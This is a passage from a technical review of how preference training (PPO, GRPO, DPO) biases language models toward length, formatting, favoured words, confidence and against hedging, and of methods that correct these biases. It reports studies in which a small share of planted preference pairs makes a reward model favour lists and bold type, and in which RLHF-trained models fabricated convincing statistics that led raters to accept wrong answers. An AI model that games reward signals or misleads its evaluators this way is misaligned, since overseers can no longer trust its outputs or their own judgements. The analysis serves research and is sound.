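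The critic's error matters more than the sign of the reward. If the critic correctly forecast −0.5 throughout the unsolvable problems, its forecast would never change and nothing would favour longer answers. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the critic lags behind because it starts near zero and a penalty holds it close to its previous values. Setting λ to 1 stops the fading, but they report that training becomes slower and less stable because the critic's errors then add up over the whole answer.

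They also used PPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight problems it could sometimes solve. The average length of its answers to a standard set of 500 mathematics questions fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2 to 81.0 percent. This matches the prediction for positive rewards but is weaker evidence than it seems. Before this training, the model's correct answers to those questions averaged about 3,500 tokens and its incorrect ones about 11,500. If correct answers to the training problems were also shorter, any update rule that reinforced correct answers would have shortened the average.

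GRPO behaved differently on unsolvable problems because every advantage was zero, which left only the KL penalty. The model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens per answer, probably because short answers incur a smaller total penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* describes adding an explicit length reward to PPO to counter this effect. The reward consistently produced longer answers.

### DPO's sum over tokens

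In DPO, an answer's length affects its implicit reward, which is β times a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes every token of an answer 2 percent more probable than under the starting model. A 100-token answer then gains an implicit reward of about 0.2, and a 500-token answer gains about 1.0. When the two answers in a pair differ greatly in length, small changes in the probabilities of the longer answer's tokens can account for most of the difference in implicit reward.

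The longer answer also supplies more of the gradient, because DPO gives every token in a pair a weight of the same size. Most of the update therefore raises the longer answer's probability if it won and lowers it if it lost. Summing over tokens thus seems to amplify whatever length preference the data contain, without determining its direction. The DPO runs of Singhal and colleagues fit this, since answers grew longer on three datasets in which the longer answer won somewhat more than half the time, but the data alone might have caused that growth.

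*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) treated this problem as a separate research topic. Later that year, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offered a proof that DPO's training process is sensitive to length. It modifies the likelihood to reduce this sensitivity, and reports answers 10 to 40 percent shorter and better results than existing methods.

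*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues the opposite, that the sum penalizes verbosity because long texts have lower probabilities. This would be true of a loss that used only the policy's probabilities. DPO compares them with the starting model's probabilities, so both sums are zero at the start of training, regardless of the answers' lengths.

One correction is to divide each sum by the answer's length. Both answers in the example above would then gain 0.002. This removes the longer answer's advantage, but it also makes every implicit reward hundreds of times smaller. Unless the developer raises β to compensate, the policy is freer to move away from the starting model. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tried length normalisation in a variant of DPO and found clearly lower scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. It notes that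 the normalisation effectively lowers β, so the drop may have little to do with length itself.

Normalisation can also create a shortcut. *REFA* (2024) scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, without comparing it to a starting model. Later tokens are usually easier to predict than early ones, so a truncated answer tends to have a lower average. A model can therefore lower the scores of poor answers by ending them early, without learning what is wrong with them. *REFA* calls this the URSLA shortcut and counters it by penalising the probability of the end-of-answer token in every answer shorter than the longest in the batch.

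### A test that changes only the normalisation

A developer whose model writes longer and longer answers can test whether the update rule is the cause by comparing two training runs with the same starting model, prompts, reward and number of steps. One run divides each answer's loss by its own length, and the other divides it by a constant. If the growth disappears with the constant, dividing by length caused it. If the growth continues, the reward probably favours length, or longer answers really are better. With PPO, the developer should also compare λ at 0.95 and at 1.

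The constant has to be close to the average answer length, because otherwise the two runs could differ in how far each step moves the policy as well as in how they treat length. Fatemi and colleagues estimate that deleting the division makes the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much length varies by chance.

*What Broke & Why* suggests that the averaging rule is a likely cause when length rises while accuracy stays flat. With human ratings, a reward model that overvalues length would produce the same symptom. Plotting the lengths of above-average and below-average answers separately is more informative. If the averaging rule is responsible, the below-average answers should grow most. If the reward model favours length, the longer answers in each group should tend to be the above-average ones.

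Published experiments come close to this test. The correction to GSPO changed only the length factor, and answers became much longer. Huang and colleagues changed only the averaging rule, in four combinations of model and training data, but they compared accuracy instead of average answer length. Averaging within each answer gave higher accuracy with one model, and weighting all tokens equally gave higher accuracy with the other.

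The experiments on GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and λ all used tasks where a program can check the answer, and the results may not carry over to human preference rewards. In mathematics, wrong answers are often much longer than right ones, so relaxing the penalty on long failures matters a lot. A reward model trained on human comparisons may instead score longer answers higher. The sign of its scores also means little, because their zero point is arbitrary. The effect of λ depends on whether the critic's forecasts are too high or too low. If scores rise quickly and the critic lags behind, the final reward keeps exceeding the forecast, which would favour shorter answers.

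GRPO's division by answer length might reduce the effect of a reward model's bias toward long answers. Suppose scores rise linearly with length, so that an answer's advantage is proportional to its length minus the average length. After the division, longer answers are still favored, but each extra token adds less than the one before. At twice the average length, the incentive to add another token is a quarter of what it would be if the loss were divided by the average length instead. If so, a developer who switched from GRPO to Dr. GRPO could see answers to everyday questions lengthen faster.

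## Lists, favoured words, confident tone and hedging

Dividing the loss by an answer's length acts on length directly. PPO, GRPO and DPO have no comparable rule for bullets, particular words or a confident tone, so when training makes these more common, the reward is the most likely cause. To check this, some researchers score two versions of an answer with a reward model, one with the feature and one without, to measure whether the feature raises the reward. Others count the feature in a language model's answers before and after training to measure what the policy learned. The results can differ because a policy that almost never uses a feature may not learn it, even if the feature would raise the reward.

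### Who prefers lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting takes few tokens. In Markdown, the plain-text notation that chat software turns into formatted text, a bullet needs a marker and a line break, and bold type needs asterisks around a phrase. Each bullet or bold phrase usually adds about two tokens. An emoji takes one to a few tokens, and "Sure" at the start of an answer takes one.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in four preference datasets. One contained about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two models and choose the better answer. Another contained about 170,000 judgements by GPT-4. Both the people and GPT-4 tended to prefer answers with more bold type, lists and exclamation marks, and with an affirmative tone, as in "Sure, here are five countries". These preferences were typically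 stronger in GPT-4, which also favoured emojis and links, while people did not.

The evidence about people is only correlational. A better model may write both better answers and more lists, so lists could be common among preferred answers even if people don't prefer lists. The features also overlap. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for five countries that start with S opened with "Sure" and gave a numbered list. Zhang and colleagues use this preferred answer to illustrate both the taste for lists and the taste for an affirmative tone.

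They tested language-model judges more carefully by taking answers with a given feature, removing only that feature, and having each judge compare the two versions. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with the feature, with ties counted as half. A judge with no preference would score 50. With 200 pairs per feature, chance alone moves the result by about 3.5 points.

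| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 28.5 |

(The paper's detailed counts of wins and ties imply 71 for GPT-4 on lists, not 75.8.)

All five judges favoured bold type, but their preferences on emojis and tone differed. Training a policy against Skywork-Critic would encourage emojis, while training it against FsfairX would discourage them. Retraining FsfairX to remove several other biases produced OffsetBias, which had a weaker preference for bold type but a stronger one for lists.

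A score of 50 isn't necessarily ideal, since a list can make steps easier to follow. But bold type would have to help the reader almost every time to justify a score of 98 or 99. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 compared two answers that correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow, and ranked the more rigorous one higher. After Zhang and colleagues put some words of the less rigorous answer in bold, GPT-4 ranked that one higher instead.

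### Planting a preference for lists

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started from UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons made by GPT-4, deleted the pairs containing the feature, and added a few artificial pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and repeated the matched comparison.

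| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | List preferred | Bold preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14 percent is at most about 100 pairs. Those pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists from 51 to 71.5 percent.

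One hundred planted pairs are probably enough because the two answers in each pair differ only in the list, so the reward model can reduce its loss on that pair only by scoring lists higher. The deletions also removed any pair in which a plain answer beat a list. Ordinary preference data contain many such pairs, so 100 planted pairs would probably have less effect there. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a format preference from very little evidence when nothing in the data contradicts it.

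Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against a reward model with both biases. Its data included 0.7 percent planted pairs for bold type and 1.4 percent for lists, about 2 percent altogether. The starting model had only had supervised fine-tuning. They used three methods:

- In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on those pairs.
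- In iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three rounds, and the newly trained model wrote the answers for the next round.
- In PPO, the policy learned from fresh answers throughout.

The table shows the share of answers containing each feature. The last two rows show models that other groups trained from the same starting point, using reward models that contained no planted pairs.

| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with a list |
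|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO, no planted pairs | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| PPO, no planted pairs | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Bold type shows most clearly why fresh answers matter. The starting model used it in about one answer in 270. If that rate was similar for all prompts, only about 2 percent of the groups of five answers contained any bold type, and the other 98 percent provided no comparison between answers with and without it. Offline DPO trains only on these initial groups. The first round of iterative DPO ended with about as much formatting as offline DPO produced, roughly 4 percent for bold type. At that rate, about 19 percent of the next round's groups would contain some, nearly ten times the initial share. Lists were already common at the start, and the choice of method affected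 them much less. PPO's lead of two points over offline DPO is too small to mean much.

In the last two rows, formatting also rose sharply in models whose reward models had no planted pairs. The planted pairs therefore can't fully explain the increase, and the table doesn't show how much they added. A separate experiment with offline DPO, which started from a model that already formatted heavily, is more informative about their effect. Training against the reward model without planted pairs increased formatting further, and training against those with planted pairs generally increased it more.

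The effect also appears without training. Zhang and colleagues had an untrained policy write several answers and used the biased reward model to pick one. As the number of candidates grew, the share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. This procedure doesn't update the policy, so poor credit assignment can't have caused these increases.

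The trained policies scored much higher on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.2 percent to 33.1 percent with iterative DPO and to 28.8 percent with PPO. But GPT-4 is biased towards bold type and lists, and the adjustment doesn't correct for this bias. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 76.9 to 80.5 percent with iterative DPO and fell to 73.6 percent with PPO. Some of the AlpacaEval gain is probably real, but it is impossible to say how much.

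### Removing the format preference

Deleting every pair that contains bold type or lists is a crude remedy. Zhang and colleagues lost 57 percent of their data this way, and the resulting reward model was less accurate in every category of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

A reward model that produces two scores worked better. During training, the sum of the scores is used to predict the preferred answer. An extra term in the loss pushes one score to follow the number of list items or bold words and the other to be uncorrelated with that number. The developer then keeps only the uncorrelated score. This reduced the preference for bold type from 89 percent to about 51 percent and the preference for lists from 92.5 percent to 53 percent, with little or no loss of accuracy. The developer has to know which feature to count.

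Later work suggests that this is a serious limitation. Fein and colleagues looked for a preference for style in general, without naming any feature. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers to real user prompts was of a given language model's writing, compared with nine other models. The scores from all five of their reward models correlated with this measure. The correlations were weak, around 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. The simple method that worked for length and hedging did not remove this bias. The measure mixes wording, formatting and tone, so it can't be used to identify which of them the reward models respond to.

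### The word "goblin"

A preference can attach to a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in its own products. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI doesn't give the absolute rates, so "goblin" could still have been very rare after the increase.

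The rate rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions. Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the difference came from the model following instructions, since the prompt for this personality asked for playful language. But the rate had also grown from one model to the next, and OpenAI suspected that training was a cause.

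Its researchers took answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers containing either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets the researchers checked.

The comparison needs to stay within one task. If "goblins" appeared mainly in answers to easy tasks, a comparison across all tasks would make the word look valuable when it wasn't. Within one task, the difference in average score between answers with and without the word estimates D, which determines the direction of the update. This audit therefore examines the signal that the policy receives.

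However, the comparison doesn't isolate the word. An answer with a goblin metaphor is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. A researcher could test the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the otherwise unchanged answer again, as Zhang and colleagues did with formatting. OpenAI reports no such test. It also doesn't say whether the reward came from human comparisons or from a language model's judgements, so it's unclear whether any rater liked goblins. The complaints about overfamiliarity suggest that users' tastes were not the cause.

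"Goblin" is probably one or two tokens long, and a playful metaphor can fit almost any subject, so a model can quickly learn to use the word this way, just as it can quickly learn to open a list.

### How the word spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of the word rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

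One possible explanation involves the logit, the raw number from which the model computes a word's probability. For a rare word, adding 1 to the logit multiplies the probability by about 2.7, whether the word started at one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. If training changed weights that the model uses with and without the Nerdy prompt, and this raised the logit for "goblin" by a similar amount in both cases, the two rates would grow by about the same factor, even though one stayed far below the other. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer from the Nerdy training but doesn't describe the mechanism in this detail.

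Reused data also helped spread the word "goblin". OpenAI uses some answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the word had become more common in those answers, it entered the examples, and the next model learned to imitate them. Fine-tuning can spread a word in this way without any reward for using it. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many instances of "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

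The later history fits this account. GPT-5.4 Thinking used the creature words less after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the data for later training. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it instead added an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

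This is unusually direct evidence from a deployed system, because OpenAI could examine both the reward and the policy. However, it is the company's own account, and it includes neither the underlying data nor a training run without the suspect reward.

### Stated confidence

A model can also change how sure it sounds, at the smallest scale by changing a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, and attached a random score to each answer. They then compared two versions of each answer, one with a high score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3), that differed by about one token.

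The reward models tested consistently favoured the high confidence number, on both preferred and rejected answers. This could be reasonable for the preferred answers, since a good answer may deserve confidence, but high confidence is usually a fault in a rejected answer. When the preferred answer had the low number and the rejected answer had the high one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

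Models also sound more confident after preference training. Leng and colleagues asked two models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, to rate their confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions, and compared each with its version from before preference training. The earlier versions gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores, while the trained ones mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

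This result doesn't yet show that the reward caused the change, or that the models' confidence had become less accurate. Leng and colleagues say PPO worsens calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, but their results are mixed. With Llama 3, ordinary PPO reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in nine of twelve comparisons. With Mistral, PPO slightly increased the error in five of the six comparisons where the model answered without reasoning first. PPO often made the models more accurate, and a model that nearly always claims to be certain becomes better calibrated whenever it gets more answers right.

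Leng and colleagues ran PPO again, this time asking for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model scored text that included the stated confidence. They did this with the original reward model and with one they had retrained to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The last column is the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 means that the stated confidence doesn't help distinguish the two.

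| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct answer more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, original reward model | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that calculation, average confidence was about 93 percent before PPO, 94 percent after ordinary PPO, and almost 100 percent after PPO with confidence prompts and the original reward model. In that last case, the policy apparently learned to claim near-certainty about everything. The runs in the last two rows differed only in the reward model, so the reward model explains the gap between them. With Mistral, the confidence prompts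 had less effect, but the retrained reward model still reduced the calibration error.

Leng and colleagues also tried leaving the reward model alone and correcting its score during training. The software removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and then computes

adjusted score = r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the bare answer, m is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At a stated confidence of 90 percent, an answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 and an answer that scores 1 below average loses 0.8. The correction reduced the calibration error in the same test to 0.05. It uses a high score as a sign that the answer is right, so if the reward model overrates lists, a wrong answer with a list could still earn a bonus for confidence.

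### Reward models penalise hedging

Fein and colleagues compared a plain opening, "The answer is", with a hedged one, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", which is about nine tokens longer. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

They tested this on four sets of questions about general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. When only the correct answer carried the hedge, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table gives the average drop for each reward model, followed by two results from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

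| Reward model | Average drop in points | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer without the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | 46.0% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 30.9% | 2.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 55.6% | 6.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 56.8% | 28.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46.3% | 2.4% |

The DeBERTa model lost the least accuracy because it was already close to chance without hedging. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time of the study, but on MMLU it scored an unhedged wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one more than half the time.

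The last column is the clearest sign of a bias. Both answers are wrong and differ only in whether they are hedged, and most of the reward models nearly always scored the unhedged one higher. On another set of questions, however, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6 percent of the time.

Fein and colleagues also added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to the correct answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They checked whether that label was higher on questions where the reward model had picked the correct answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but close to zero for the two weakest models. Skywork-Llama-8B could therefore match confidence labels to its own accuracy to a modest degree, but it still penalised hedged sentences heavily, so results about stated numbers or labels may not carry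 over to tone.

The penalty for hedging was easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between the reward model's internal representations of hedged and plain answers, then removed that component before the model computed its score. The average drop in accuracy from hedging shrank to less than 2 points in every model, and in two of them hedging slightly raised accuracy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed the same on average.

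All of these measurements are of reward models. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy, and they say they did not examine how far policies learn the biases. Training against Skywork-Llama-8B would strongly discourage a policy from hedging, but whether the policy stopped would also depend on how often it hedged at the start and on the KL penalty. Hedging also adds tokens, and the next section describes a run in which confidence rose under a length penalty.

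### When raters reward humility

The InstructGPT models of 2022 hedged too much. Ouyang and colleagues asked one of them what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the factors involved, and took almost 100 words to mention that the cannonball might obliterate the pumpkin. One of the listed factors was the distance between the cannonball and the pumpkin at the moment of impact, which is always zero and so can't affect the result.

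Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their model hedged too much partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. The labellers may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned this from their choices. In that case, the reward model captured the labellers' preferences correctly, but the labellers had either applied a sensible instruction too broadly or had no better answer to choose.

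The evidence for this is much weaker than that about newer reward models. Ouyang and colleagues chose the pumpkin question to illustrate the fault. They did not count how often the model hedged or test whether their reward model scored hedged answers higher. The answer is also long, so a preference for length could have produced it without any preference for humility.

Still, the explanation is plausible, and it fits a pattern in Zhang and colleagues' data. GPT-4 favoured formatting less in UltraFeedback than in AlpacaEval, although it was the judge in both. For UltraFeedback, it rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the ratings were then averaged. The datasets differ in other ways too, but both cases suggest that what a developer asks raters to judge can change which surface features they favour. There is no reason to expect all preference training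 to make models more confident, or all of it to make them more cautious.

Hedging also doesn't guarantee honesty. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the same InstructGPT model gave a cautious-sounding response that accepted the absurd premise. It wrote that there was no clear answer, then attributed several theories about the benefits to "some experts".

### Do raters make more mistakes after training?

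A change of tone matters most if it leads people to accept wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people did so before and after PPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked.

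For the passage questions, they used one reward model trained on judgements of such arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, counting only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before PPO | After PPO |
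|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall, people approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The raters don't seem to have become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

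These figures concern the raters' mistakes, and the study did not measure tone. Wen and colleagues read the arguments and found that the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stayed consistent where the earlier model sometimes contradicted itself. Inventing a statistic changes what an answer claims, so it isn't a surface feature in the sense used here. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that raters wrote. A confident tone may have contributed to the raters' errors on the passage questions, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the invented evidence.

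Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claims. They acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive, since they repeated only that one setting.

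The raters did accept more wrong answers from these particular models, but the critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce models like them. Until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the rise of 18 to 24 points is weak evidence about standard training.

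## Studies that control for length

Longer answers tend to contain more hedges, lists and information, so comparing a long answer with a short one can't show which of these affected the score. Researchers try to separate these effects by holding length fixed or by removing its effect on the score. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length and rebalanced their preference data. Dividing the loss by a constant removes the part of the length effect that comes from the update rule. Other controls adjust the evaluation of finished models, the reward model, or the reward during training. Checking that these controls worked is hard, because a policy that can no longer gain reward from length may start to exploit something else.

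### Adjusting the leaderboard

The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024). They fit a logistic regression to GPT-4's choices between a model's answers and the reference answers:

log-odds that the model wins = a + b · tanh(d / s) + c · h

Here a is the model's general advantage over the reference model, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and h is the difficulty of the question. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The benchmark then sets d to 0 and averages the predicted chance of a win over the questions.

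Suppose a is 0.2, the length term averages 0.42, and difficulty has no effect. The model's raw win rate is then about 65 percent, but its length-controlled win rate is 55 percent.

Controlling for length removes only part of its effect on win rates. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who told one model to write at different lengths and found that its length-controlled win rate still varied between 23 and 29 percent. Some of that variation could reflect real differences in quality, since a model that has to be brief may leave out something useful. As the previous section noted, the adjustment also doesn't correct for GPT-4's bias toward bold type and lists.

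Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is the relative difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each w is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The remaining strengths estimate how the models would rank if they wrote in the same style. Length was a dominant style factor in the votes, and controlling for it changed the ranking substantially.

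Both regressions, like the non-length reward gain of Singhal and colleagues, may attribute some of the value of useful extra content to length. A length-controlled score therefore protects well against padding, but it can undervalue a model whose longer answers are better.

### Changing the reward model

The two-score method that reduced the preference for bold type began as a control for length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) called it ODIN. Its two final layers, or heads, give a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, and the extra term in the loss is proportional to

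| corr(r_Q, length) | − corr(r_L, length)

Minimising this moves the effect of length into r_L, and the developer then trains the policy on r_Q alone.

On held-out preference data, the quality score's correlation with length fell almost to zero. At equal answer length, policies trained on this score did better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Two later groups found no benefit. Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that a judge preferred the ODIN policy's answers 28 percent of the time and the ordinary policy's 31 percent. They compared the policies after the same number of training steps, when ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's 261, so this doesn't contradict the original result at equal length. In the other group's attempt, the ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, which suggests that the training went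 wrong.

Bu and colleagues proposed keeping the length head and letting the reward model learn how much weight to give it for each question. The model can then reward length when the user requests a detailed explanation but not when the user requests a date. With this change, the judge preferred the new policy 37 percent of the time and the ordinary one 28 percent. The new policy's responses were also shorter, at 228 tokens against 261. The result comes from a single run, but the idea addresses a problem with the stricter methods. Discarding the length score more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

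Another approach changes the training pairs. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) observe that content and length vary together in ordinary preference data, so no amount of it shows what would happen if only one of them changed. They use a language model to create the missing examples by rewriting answers, either changing the length while keeping the meaning or changing the content while keeping the length, for instance by removing a detail or substituting a different fact. To decide what counts as equal length, they sort answers into five groups from very short to very long.

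The rewrites also help to find preferences that depend on length. For a pair of answers A and B, Kim and colleagues produce K versions of each at other lengths and compare every version with the other answer. Roughly, they flag the pair when

flips after rewriting A + flips after rewriting B > K

A flag means that changing only the length reversed the preference in more than half of the 2K comparisons. The researchers then retrain the reward model on selected rewrites.

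Kim and colleagues expect training on pairs of equal length to gradually weaken the reward model's preference for length. But if the reward model simply adds a fixed bonus for each word, the bonus is the same for both answers and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so training on the pair doesn't reduce it. Such training may still help by improving how the reward model judges content, as the off-topic pairs of Singhal and colleagues seemed to do. Kim and colleagues also assume that any preference between two answers of equal length must be about content, but it could also be due to bold type or a confident opening.

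According to Lamparth and colleagues, the method raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19 to 37 percent, with shorter answers. The gain is large, but it comes from one family of 3-billion-parameter models. Their test of the reward model used only pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test can't detect overcorrection for length.

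### Correcting a finished reward model

Some controls leave the reward model's training alone and adjust its scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the average score at each length and subtract it:

corrected score = r(x, y) − f(length of y)

Locally weighted regression fits the curve f, predicting the score at a given length mainly from answers of similar length. Subtracting this prediction from an answer's score shows how much better it scored than others of its length. The correction needs no retraining, but it assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points. Using corrected scores to pick the preference pairs for DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 9.5 points over DPO with uncorrected scores.

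Fein and colleagues instead remove length from the reward model's internal representation, with the method they used for hedging. Here the direction p is the average difference between the vectors that reach the final layer for verbose and for concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, scaled to length 1. Before scoring a new answer with vector h, they compute

h′ = h − (p · h) p

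The product p · h measures how strongly the answer registers as verbose. After the subtraction, h′ has no component along p, so the final layer can't use that direction.

This correction can lower or raise the correlation between score and length. On RewardBench 2, removing the direction reduced the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa reward model, which favoured long answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalised padded mathematics solutions, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent, which Fein and colleagues consider acceptable because the loss is within the 5-point margin they had set. On the mathematics solutions, removing the direction narrowed the score gap between verbose and concise versions without making the reward models worse at recognising concise correct ones.

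### A length penalty in the reward

The most direct control is to charge the policy for each token. Lamparth and colleagues trained on

R = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

With λ at 8, every extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 8 points. The hedged opening from the previous section is about nine tokens longer than the plain one, which lowers its reward by 0.72 points.

This is the reward behind the GRPO runs with Skywork-Llama-8B described earlier. The researchers trained the small Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts with four random seeds for each λ (0, 4 and 8). They then tested the policies on tasks not used in training, including MMLU, which is multiple choice, and TriviaQA, where the model gives a factual answer in its own words. On TriviaQA they also asked the model how likely its answer was to be right, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the answer matched the correct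 one.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
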